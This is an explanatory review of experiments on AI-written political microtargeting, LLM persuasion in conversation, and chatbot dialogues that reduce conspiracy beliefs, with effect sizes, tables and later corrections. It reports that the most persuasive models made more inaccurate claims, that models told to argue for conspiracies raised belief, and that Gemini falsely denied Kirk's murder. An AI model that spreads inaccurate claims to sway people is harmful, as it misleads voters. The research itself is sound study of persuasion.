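# Tailored AI political messages: what experiments on microtargeting and persuasion show

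## What is a tailored political message, and how is its effect measured?

Political microtargeting means fitting political messages to personal data about their recipients, such as age, party or personality. Online, a campaign gathers data on voters' backgrounds and habits, predicts what each voter cares about, and picks advertisements to match. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) gives the example of a party that promotes family aid to families and student benefits to students. People used to have to write every version of a message, which kept the number small. Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are AI systems that learn from text to write messages and hold conversations. They can write a different version for each voter in seconds and at very little cost.

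Much of the public concern about microtargeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm. It used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). It is much less clear whether those advertisements worked, and MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* makes the same point about the whole debate since.

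Tailoring, in the sense that matters for LLMs, means changing the message itself to fit what is known about the recipient. Campaigns also use personal data to decide whom to contact, but that is a different activity, and Druckman (2023) leaves it out of his review, *Persuasive Political Targeting*. He does not count a reminder to vote sent only to likely supporters as matched unless something in its content, sender or setting fits those supporters in particular.

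### What a message can be fitted to

Messages are easiest to tailor to basic facts about a person, such as age, party, ethnicity and occupation. Voter databases already hold much of this information. An experiment by Flores and Coppock, included in Druckman's review, compared Spanish-language campaign ads with identical ads in English. The Spanish versions raised support for the candidates among bilingual viewers and lowered it among people who spoke only English, so an ad tailored to one demographic group can lose votes when people outside that group see it.

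Values and personality are harder to observe, and a campaign usually has to infer them from questionnaires or online behaviour. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) credits Matz and colleagues with the first experimental test of this approach, which Cambridge Analytica was later found to be using. Results are mixed. Druckman lists both a study by Feinberg and Willer, which found that conservatives became more favourable to environmental laws when the argument appealed to purity and sanctity, and one by Severson and Coleman, in which religious and economic arguments for climate policy did not persuade conservatives.

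A message can also respond to the reasons a person gives for a belief. No voter database contains these reasons, so someone has to ask. Two voters of the same age, party and temperament may distrust the same election for unrelated reasons, and an argument that addresses one voter's reasons won't address the other's. An LLM can ask for a person's reasons and respond immediately, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 do with believers in conspiracy theories in a 2024 experiment in *Science*.

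Finally, a message can fit the opinion the person already holds. Politicians have long done this by stressing the positions they share with an audience. Endres found that when Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign did so with Democrats and independents, they became more likely to stay at home or to support him. The campaign used shared opinions to influence votes. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to simply agree with its user, is not an attempt to influence anyone, so an experiment that measures only whether people change their minds could miss its effects.

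These distinctions matter because a result about one kind of tailoring is weak evidence about the others. Even if an LLM is no more persuasive when given a voter's age and party, it might be much more persuasive when given the voter's reasons for their views.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

Researchers measure persuasion with randomised experiments. They recruit thousands of people and randomly assign each to read a message or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something irrelevant. Then they ask everyone the same question, such as how strongly they support a carbon tax on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the assignment is random, the message is the only systematic difference between the groups. If the control group averages 50 and those who read the message average 56, the persuasive effect is 6 points. This average doesn't show how many people changed their views. Everyone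 who read the message may have shifted by 6 points, or a tenth of them by 60 and the rest not at all.

A different random sample of people would have given a somewhat different number. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. When the interval for a difference between two groups includes zero, the difference is "not statistically significant". Often this means only that the experiment was too small to tell whether there is a difference.

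In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, whose answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval around the difference between two groups reaches about 2.6 points in either direction. If the tailored message came out 0.5 points ahead of the generic one, the interval would run from −2.1 to 3.1, so tailoring could have backfired or added 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5, the researchers would need roughly 56,000 people in each group (fewer if they also recorded opinions beforehand and adjusted for them). To show that two messages work equally well, they would need an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference large enough to matter. So when Hackenburg and Margetts report no significant advantage for tailored GPT-4 messages, the width of the interval matters as much as the lack of significance.

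Some studies ask people how persuasive they found the message instead of asking their opinion on the issue. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports four studies of ads matched to personality, estimates that a better match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. It counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale of perceived persuasiveness. People can rate an argument as persuasive without changing their opinion, so these ratings are weaker evidence than a measured change of view.

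### What a tailored message has to beat

An effect of 6 points over the control group shows that a tailored message works, but not whether the tailoring contributed. A generic message, written without any information about the reader, might have done just as well. The relevant measure is the tailoring gain, which is the persuasive effect of the tailored message minus that of the best generic message.

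Suppose a campaign has two messages and two equally large groups of voters. Message A moves the first group by 6 points and the second by 4. Message B moves the first group by 5 points and the second by 7.

| What the campaign sends | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B to everyone | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| A or B at random | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| To each group, the message that works better there | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
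| To each group, the message that works worse there | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

B is the best single message, with an average of 6 points. Targeting yields 6.5, so the gain from tailoring is 0.5. A campaign that compared its targeted messages only with sending no message would attribute all 6.5 points to targeting, although sending B to everyone would have produced 6 of them.

In general, write $w_g$ for the share of voters in group $g$ and $\tau_{mg}$ for the effect of message $m$ in that group. Then

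$$\text{tailoring gain} = \sum_g w_g \max_m \tau_{mg} \;-\; \max_m \sum_g w_g \tau_{mg}$$

The left-hand sum uses the best message for each group, and the right-hand term uses the best single message for everybody. They differ only if no single message is best in every group. Differences in how easily groups are persuaded are not enough. If A moved the two groups by 6 and 8 points, and B by 5 and 7, the second group would be more persuadable, but A would be best in both and the gain would be zero. Knowing who is persuadable would help a campaign decide where to spend its money, but would not give it a reason to write a second message.

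The formula also assumes that the campaign knows the effects, when in practice it has to guess them from limited data or with an LLM's help. A campaign that guessed wrong and mixed up the two groups in the table would get 4.5 points, 1.5 fewer than if it hadn't tailored at all. The gain measured in an experiment can therefore be negative.

The measured benefit of targeting depends on what it is compared with. In the example, using the same two messages, targeting beats the mismatched messages by 2 points, a random choice by 1 and the best single message by 0.5. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) used the random comparison by showing each person in the control group one of five anti-Biden ads chosen at random. Targeting can beat that benchmark just by avoiding the weakest of the five ads.

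A further problem with comparing matched and mismatched messages is that most of the gap between them can come from the mismatched messages lowering support. In a climate study described by Impact of Social Sciences (2025), a research blog at the London School of Economics, support for climate protection rose among people who saw messages the researchers predicted they would like, but fell by more among those who saw messages they were expected to dislike. The individually targeted messages beat a single broad appeal only among people who were already pro-climate.

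This probably explains part of a disagreement in the literature. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) treats the benefits of microtargeting as well established, whereas the review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes that microtargeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive message. They can both be right if they compare microtargeted messages with different alternatives. The best single message is the fair benchmark for measuring what tailoring adds to a campaign's power, because campaigns do look for that message. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, drew on an archive of 146 advertising experiments that campaigns had run for themselves.

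### What was known before the LLM experiments

If targeting helps only when different messages work best in different groups, its value depends largely on how differently groups respond. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) is an unusually broad test of this with real campaign ads. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, the researchers took a new sample of Americans, usually 1,000 or 2,000 people, and randomly assigned each person to watch either one of that week's presidential campaign ads (in most weeks, some watched two) or a car insurance commercial as a placebo. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. In total, the study included 59 experiments with 49 ads and 34,000 people.

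The average ad moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 scale points in the direction its makers wanted. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is about 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.2. The average ad also moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These figures measure the effect of one extra ad in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, not the effect of the whole campaign.

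Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. The clearest exception was that Democrats' ratings moved by 0.106 scale points after pro-Democratic ads and by −0.026 after pro-Republican ones. Republicans' ratings moved little, and by about the same amount, after both kinds of ads. Even the difference among Democrats is of limited use for tailoring, because a campaign chooses only among ads for its own side.

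Coppock and colleagues ran four tests of whether the true effects were all identical. For each test, the p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much variation if they were. Three tests could not reject identical effects, with p-values of 0.09, 0.07 and 0.096. The paper misprints the last as 0.96, which *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects without changing the conclusions. The fourth test, on candidate ratings within subgroups of voters, rejected identical effects with a p-value of 0.0002. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects across ads and subgroups was 0.15 scale points, or nearly 4 points out of 100. Coppock and colleagues regard this as small, but compared with an average effect of 1.2 points, it leaves some room for targeting if a campaign can predict which ads work best for which voters.

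There is another reason not to conclude from the study that tailoring fails. Druckman argues that this line of work tested general messages, which nobody had designed for a particular type of person. People would be expected to respond to such messages in similar ways. The work he 
discusses includes an earlier analysis of 27 survey experiments, in which none of six personal characteristics changed the effects. Coppock and colleagues also did not measure personality or moral values.

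Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested targeting against the demanding benchmark in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (PNAS, 2023). According to MIT News, the first phase, in 2022, included more than 23,000 people, who either watched one of many video ads or got only basic information about the policy at issue, which was the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 or a universal basic income. The researchers used these data to train a machine-learning model to predict which ad would work best for which kind of person. In the second phase, over 5,000 new participants saw the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or no ad. New participants were needed because the ad that scores best among many has usually benefited from chance, so its original score overstates its effect.

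Targeting was about 70% more persuasive than the best single ad and, by Druckman's account, 200% more persuasive than an arbitrarily chosen one. The 70% is relative to the best ad's effect, so if that ad moves people by 2 points, targeting adds 1.4. The benefit differed substantially between the two policies. In a further experiment, with ads that covered several issues at once and targeting based on other personal traits, targeting did not beat the best single ad.

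The researchers also varied how many characteristics of each person the model knew, from one to four. Tailoring the ad to a single characteristic, such as party, produced the full advantage, and adding more did not make it more persuasive. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," said co-author David Rand, stressing "micro".

All of this targeting meant choosing among finished ads based on the recorded reactions of thousands of people. When an LLM is given a voter's age and party and writes a new message, there are no recorded reactions to that message. The LLM has to predict what will persuade the voter from what it learned in training.

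## Does knowing who the voter is make an AI message more persuasive?

In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available model, could make that prediction. They recruited 8,587 Americans online and asked each for ten facts of the kind campaigns can find in voter databases: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and level of political engagement. A web application then passed some of these facts to GPT-4, which immediately wrote a message of about 200 words on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy.

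The researchers divided people at random into four groups. A tenth read no message. Another 16% read a generic message, which GPT-4 wrote knowing nothing about them. The largest group, 64%, read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, and the remaining tenth read one tailored to attributes they didn't have. This last group helps to separate the effect of a good fit from anything else that an instruction to tailor might do to GPT-4's writing. GPT-4 had orders to let the attributes guide its arguments, tone and style without ever mentioning them. Afterwards everyone answered five questions about the issue. The persuasive effects, in points, were:

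| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Tailoring reduced persuasion by an average of 1.37 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points, so tailoring may have reduced persuasion substantially or increased it by a little under a point. Tappin and colleagues got a 70% gain by choosing among finished ads. A gain of that size would have been more than 4 points here, which is hard to reconcile with the data.

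The results varied considerably by issue. On China and NATO, correctly tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than generic ones. On digital privacy they were slightly more persuasive, but messages tailored to someone else had the same advantage, so the fit can't be the reason. Hardly any message changed opinions on renewable energy, probably because support was already very high.

The generic message wasn't even a particularly strong baseline. GPT-4 wrote a new one for each reader from a short request. Hackenburg and Margetts call it the "best message", but they didn't pick it from a pool of candidates. A campaign that tested dozens of messages and kept the most persuasive one would presumably have done better.

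Extra information about the voter made little difference. Each additional attribute added 0.13 points (p = 0.20), messages tailored to nine attributes did no better than messages tailored to one, and no attribute was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but this was one of six subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

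Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive arguments for a policy may be about the policy itself and work on most people alike. Alternatively, GPT-4 may misrepresent what particular groups think. An earlier evaluation of nine LLMs found that none accurately reproduced the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. Or GPT-4 may get a group's most common opinion right but attribute it to every member, perhaps as a side effect of training on human feedback. A message for "a Democrat" would then read like a stereotype and put off Democrats who don't fit it. A better model might make tailoring more effective if the problem is GPT-4's crude representation of voters, but not if the same arguments work on everyone.

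The sample leaned liberal and Democratic, and the experiment used one model, one prompt style and a single static message. Hackenburg and Margetts therefore describe their result as a lower bound on what LLMs can do with personal data, and suggest that tailoring may help more in a conversation.

### Demographics or psychology?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalised persuasion, objected to the experiment in a letter to the journal. According to *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected from "simple sociodemographics" because psychological traits would have given the model more information to use.

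Hackenburg and Margetts accept the criticism about weak personalisation. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would best persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. They find the other objection puzzling, because party, race and age are strongly related to political attitudes, and because campaigns have these data, unlike personality scores. They also deny having concluded that personalisation can't work. The reply is convincing about what campaigns can do with the data they hold, but it doesn't settle whether better data would make a model more persuasive. Much of the evidence for that comes from Matz and Teeny's own experiments.

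In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total and found significant effects of matching in 20 of 33 tests. In most of these, people rated or compared messages. In one study, 192 people divided 100 points among five speeches in favour of climate action, which ChatGPT had written to appeal to different moral values. People who cared more about fairness gave more points to the fairness speech, and those who cared more about loyalty gave more to the loyalty speech. This is good evidence that ChatGPT can tailor a speech to a value and that people who hold that value like the result. But it doesn't show that the speeches persuaded anyone, because even a committed opponent of climate policy could have given all 100 points to one speech without changing their mind.

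Effects on donations were less reliable. In one study, people who were one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians whose speeches appealed to liberal rather than conservative values. In a later, preregistered study, each person saw only one of two climate speeches. People rated the better-matched speech higher, but it did not significantly raise the amount they said they would donate.

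Only the last study included generic messages, and it advertised consumer products. ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to the most pronounced personality trait of each of 297 people. Those who first saw the personalised holiday ad were willing to spend $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000. The difference for sneakers was not significant. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that their other studies can't show whether matched messages did better than a neutral one or mismatched messages did worse.

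They had also planned to use each person's whole personality profile, but gave up because ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent message. Something similar may have happened when Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 nine attributes.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky asked British participants to rate ten political ads and checked whether ads scored higher when their style suited the person's openness to new experiences. The estimate of 2,490 extra people persuaded comes from a simulation based on these ratings, not on changed opinions. The simulation compares a perfect match with a typical mismatch, so the estimate doesn't show how much tailoring improves on a good generic message.

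The effect was also smaller when AI wrote the ads. For real Facebook ads, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered ratings by 0.07 or 0.08 on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.03 for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten, and 0.01 for GPT-3's ads, which was not statistically significant.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky defend their use of perceived persuasiveness with a meta-analysis in which it correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation, so people can rate an ad as persuasive without being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in recent experiments on charitable giving, where changes in a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

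Teeny and Matz make the current case for personalisation in a 2026 review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*. According to *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), a Kellogg Insight article about the review, existing research generally finds that individualised messages perform better than generic ones. On this view, demographics may be too broad to help much, while values, beliefs and personality look more promising. Chatbots could supply such information, since people often confide in them. Most studies so far have tailored messages to a single trait, so combinations remain largely untested. Too much personalisation could also backfire if people find it creepy.

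Better data could plausibly make tailored messages more persuasive, but the claim that individualised messages generally beat generic ones relies heavily on ratings and on studies of consumer products. Political experiments that measured opinions and compared tailored messages with a generic one have been less favourable to tailoring.

### Later comparisons with and without personal data

In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819) for *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to traits and beliefs they had reported at the start of the survey, and others had a six-turn exchange with GPT-4. In half of these exchanges GPT-4 argued its case directly, and in the rest it conducted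 a "motivational interview", meant to help people find their own reasons to change their position.

The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct argument, with effects of roughly 2.5 to 4 points, although the researchers had expected it to be the weakest. The motivational interview often did worst, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The study could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, which is between a third and two-thirds of the whole effect, so it could easily have missed a modest gain from tailoring.

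Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise the core argument of each message in one sentence. The summaries largely overlapped across groups, so GPT-4 had changed the presentation for each reader but kept much the same argument. This reassured the researchers that differences in argument quality weren't distorting the comparison. It also leaves open what would happen if a model chose a different argument for each voter, as a campaign would presumably want.

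The most striking result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The experiment assigned 900 Americans to short, timed debates against another participant or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Debating GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

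That figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human debater without it, so it combines the effects of changing the persuader and adding the information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreports it as a comparison with a persuader that had no personalisation data, and cites it as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The paper's own experiment uses personalised messages from every model it compares, so it can't show what tailoring adds.

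Salvi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without personal information. Adding it raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07). The original article had reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attribute that result to a calculation error and withdraw the claim that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperforms GPT-4 without it. The estimate is still fairly large, but with 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, it is too uncertain to tell a substantial benefit from none.

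The literature probably looks more divided than it is because people confuse different baselines. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting, and contrasts an experiment in which personalised GPT-4 beat human debaters with others that found weak results. These findings need not conflict, because a model can beat humans without gaining anything from personal data. The same paper describes three experiments on political chatbots in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in a post-hoc analysis. None of them had a group that received unpersonalised answers, and a fourth experiment that added one did not confirm the finding.

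Outside politics, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) isolates the effect of tailoring in LLM-written appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second of its two studies but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of reader did worst in both. Hackenburg and Margetts had similarly found that generic messages beat wrongly tailored ones by about 3 points (p = 0.016). The evidence that wrong tailoring hurts may be stronger than the evidence that correct tailoring helps, which matters for a campaign with unreliable data.

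The evidence is also limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. Its selection must have been narrow, given the experiments above, but the finding still suggests that most research on LLM persuasion hasn't addressed the question.

### The largest experiment

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomized whether the model would use personal information. The simplest method added the person's initial opinion, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. More elaborate methods added age, gender, education, ideology, party and other details,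 and used this information to train the model or to select the replies most likely to persuade that person.

Personalisation added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. The experiment was large enough to show a real but small benefit, about 5% of the average effect of 9.4 points, which explains why smaller studies kept failing to find it. The gain is also well within the interval implied by Hackenburg and Margetts' results.

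These models had much more information than ten demographic facts, which weakens the objection that poor data explain the earlier null results. It doesn't rule that objection out, because the models weren't given personality scores. The closest test was an instruction to appeal to the person's core moral values, which the model had to guess because it had no measurement of them. This instruction did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

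Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. That difference is about five times the gain from personalisation. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Developers' training choices also mattered. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.

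Conversation was also more persuasive than static text, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5, whereas Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the immediate change. The participants were paid and chatted for nine minutes on average, and it is unclear how many voters would do that voluntarily.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, the effect reached 15.9 points and almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely,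 a model gets more facts wrong when it tries to include as many as it can.

The 0.43 figure measures only the gain from giving a model personal information before a conversation starts. Models without that information could still tailor their arguments to the reasons people gave during the conversation, which averaged seven turns. Some of the advantage of conversation over static text may come from this tailoring.

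## Can a conversation that answers a person's own reasons change a political belief?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts at debunking mostly failed because they didn't address each believer's own evidence. A standard rebuttal of the idea that 9/11 was an inside job may never mention the detail that convinced a particular reader. Committed believers also often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. An LLM is harder to outmatch because its training data includes information about almost any well-known theory.

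Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who leaned towards believing their theory, and randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated topic with the model. For conversations about the theory, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the person's rating and reasons and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, all participants rated their statement again. They knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

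In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The debunking group lost about a fifth of its initial belief in both experiments. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. Among people who believed in fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, the effect was 10.6 points (5.5 to 15.7), so the method also worked on a belief closely tied to party loyalty. These effects are much larger than the 1 or 2 points typical of a campaign ad, although people who start near the top of a scale also have more room than most to move down.

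### The 2026 correction

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers gave the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

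The corrected version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released in September 2026, has 748 screened participants from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. The primary analyses use the 2,044 people with complete ratings, down from the 2,190 in the original abstract. The overall reduction in belief is still about 20%. The figures of 16.8, 12.3 and 10.6 points come from the 2024 article. The first two have probably changed little, but the election-fraud figure is based on far fewer people and is more sensitive to who passes the screening.

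The basic effect would stand even without the 2024 data, because other experiments have reproduced it. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports that he and his students did so in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The original team also repeated the test with new participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that the dialogue in that test reduced belief by 13.1 points relative to an unrelated conversation (9.7 to 16.5).

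### Which part of the conversation does the work?

The original control group talked about something irrelevant, so the 16.8 points measure everything about the debunking dialogue at once, from its facts and their fit with the person's reasons to its friendly tone. *Just the Facts* changes one feature at a time. In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 Americans discussed their theory with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the procedure. The second, with 903 people, tested whether a conversation was needed at all. Belief fell by these amounts:

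| Version | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Exchange framed as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Rated statement leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before the person gives their evidence | 10.3 |
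| AI told to persuade without evidence or counterargument | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2 (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without evidence differed clearly from the standard dialogue. An earlier abstract of *Just the facts* reported a null effect for this version, but the newer analysis finds a small fall in belief. In the second experiment, belief also fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation, so the effect of talking without evidence may be closer to 2 points than to 4.

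Without evidence, GPT-4 used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. It often asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It built about as much rapport as in the standard dialogue but persuaded few people. When the researchers told GPT-4 only to inform, rapport dropped sharply but the effect did not. Rapport therefore seems to be neither sufficient nor necessary for a large effect.

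The number of facts doesn't seem to explain the effect either, and a few relevant ones may be enough. Short replies contained half as many words and a third fewer factual claims (17.7 per conversation instead of 26.2), but they did 2.7 points better than the standard ones, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. In the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the short replies would have done about 2.5 points worse.

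The effect doesn't depend on deference to a machine. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people by Boissin, Costello and colleagues, belief fell by similar amounts when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The evidence doesn't have to be true either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could also raise belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them.

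The comparisons in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so several of the features that seemed not to matter could still add a few points each.

A bigger problem is that the experiment didn't test tailoring separately from evidence. Every version that contained facts also fitted them to the participant, and telling GPT-4 to avoid evidence and counterargument also stopped it from answering the person's reasons. The experiment shows that stories and empathy are a poor substitute for evidence, but it can't show whether the evidence has to be personal. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to GPT-4 removed several features at once, and they suggest varying personalisation separately in future work.

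The second experiment separates tailoring from conversation. A single message that responded to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of the full dialogue (58% to 101%), so most of the change comes from the first reply, though further rounds may help.

### Do the facts have to fit the person?

To measure how much tailoring adds to persuasion, researchers would have to compare a tailored rebuttal with the best generic one. No experiment has done exactly this for political conspiracy theories, but several come close.

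In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI fact-checked the specific claim each person described, and in one of two versions it also tried to fit its argument to the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated dialogue or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. The two versions did not differ significantly, so appealing to people's values brought no clear extra benefit. However, the bare statement contained no facts, which makes it a much weaker comparison than a good generic rebuttal.

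Two experiments on conspiracy theories that had only just appeared provide a better comparison. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited Americans soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses include 472 people from the first experiment and 1,042 from the second, all of whom held conspiratorial beliefs about the event. Half of the participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini set up to change their minds. A quarter read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the event, with sources, and the rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

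| Advantage of the debunking dialogue, in points | Trump attempt | Kirk assassination |
|---|---|---|
| Over the cats-or-dogs conversation | 6.95 | 7.48 |
| Over the list of facts | 5.60 | 6.48 |

By subtraction, the list lowered belief by only about 1 point. This is the best evidence so far that generic facts are much less effective than a tailored dialogue. The Kirk result is more secure because the dialogue's advantage over the list holds even under the most pessimistic assumptions about people who dropped out. Under the same assumptions, the advantage in the Trump experiment could be zero, since 32 people abandoned the debunking dialogue and nobody abandoned the list.

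But tailoring alone doesn't explain the gap of about 6 points, because the list reported what was known about the event without arguing against any theory, whereas Gemini explained why the known facts didn't support a plot. A persuasive essay against the most popular theories would have been a tougher comparison. So little was known about the man who shot at Trump that Gemini used fewer factual arguments than in dialogues about older theories, and more often stressed how much was still uncertain or asked what would count as evidence. The effects were roughly half the size of those in the 2024 experiments, which may reflect the shortage of facts, though the models and participants also differed.

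LLMs also have trouble with events that happened after their training data ends. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly told people that he had not been murdered.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, made the information more equal between articles and conversations. Shortly before the 2024 US election, they gave 5,432 registered voters material written by GPT-4o, either as articles or through a scripted chatbot that covered the same content. Some received arguments against rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and the rest received material on neutral topics. Everyone then read real articles that made the false claims. "Prebunking" like this aims to protect people before they meet a rumour, and participants didn't have to believe the rumours to take part.

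Taken together, the chatbot and the articles reduced agreement with the rumours by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 3 points out of 100. After the election the effect was 0.20. The researchers had expected the chatbot to do better, but the articles reduced belief by a comparable amount. The article groups had only 624 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The chatbot could answer questions and objections, but it was scripted to keep returning to the prepared material. Turning a fixed set of arguments into a conversation therefore seems to add little, which fits the strong result for a single message in *Just the Facts*.

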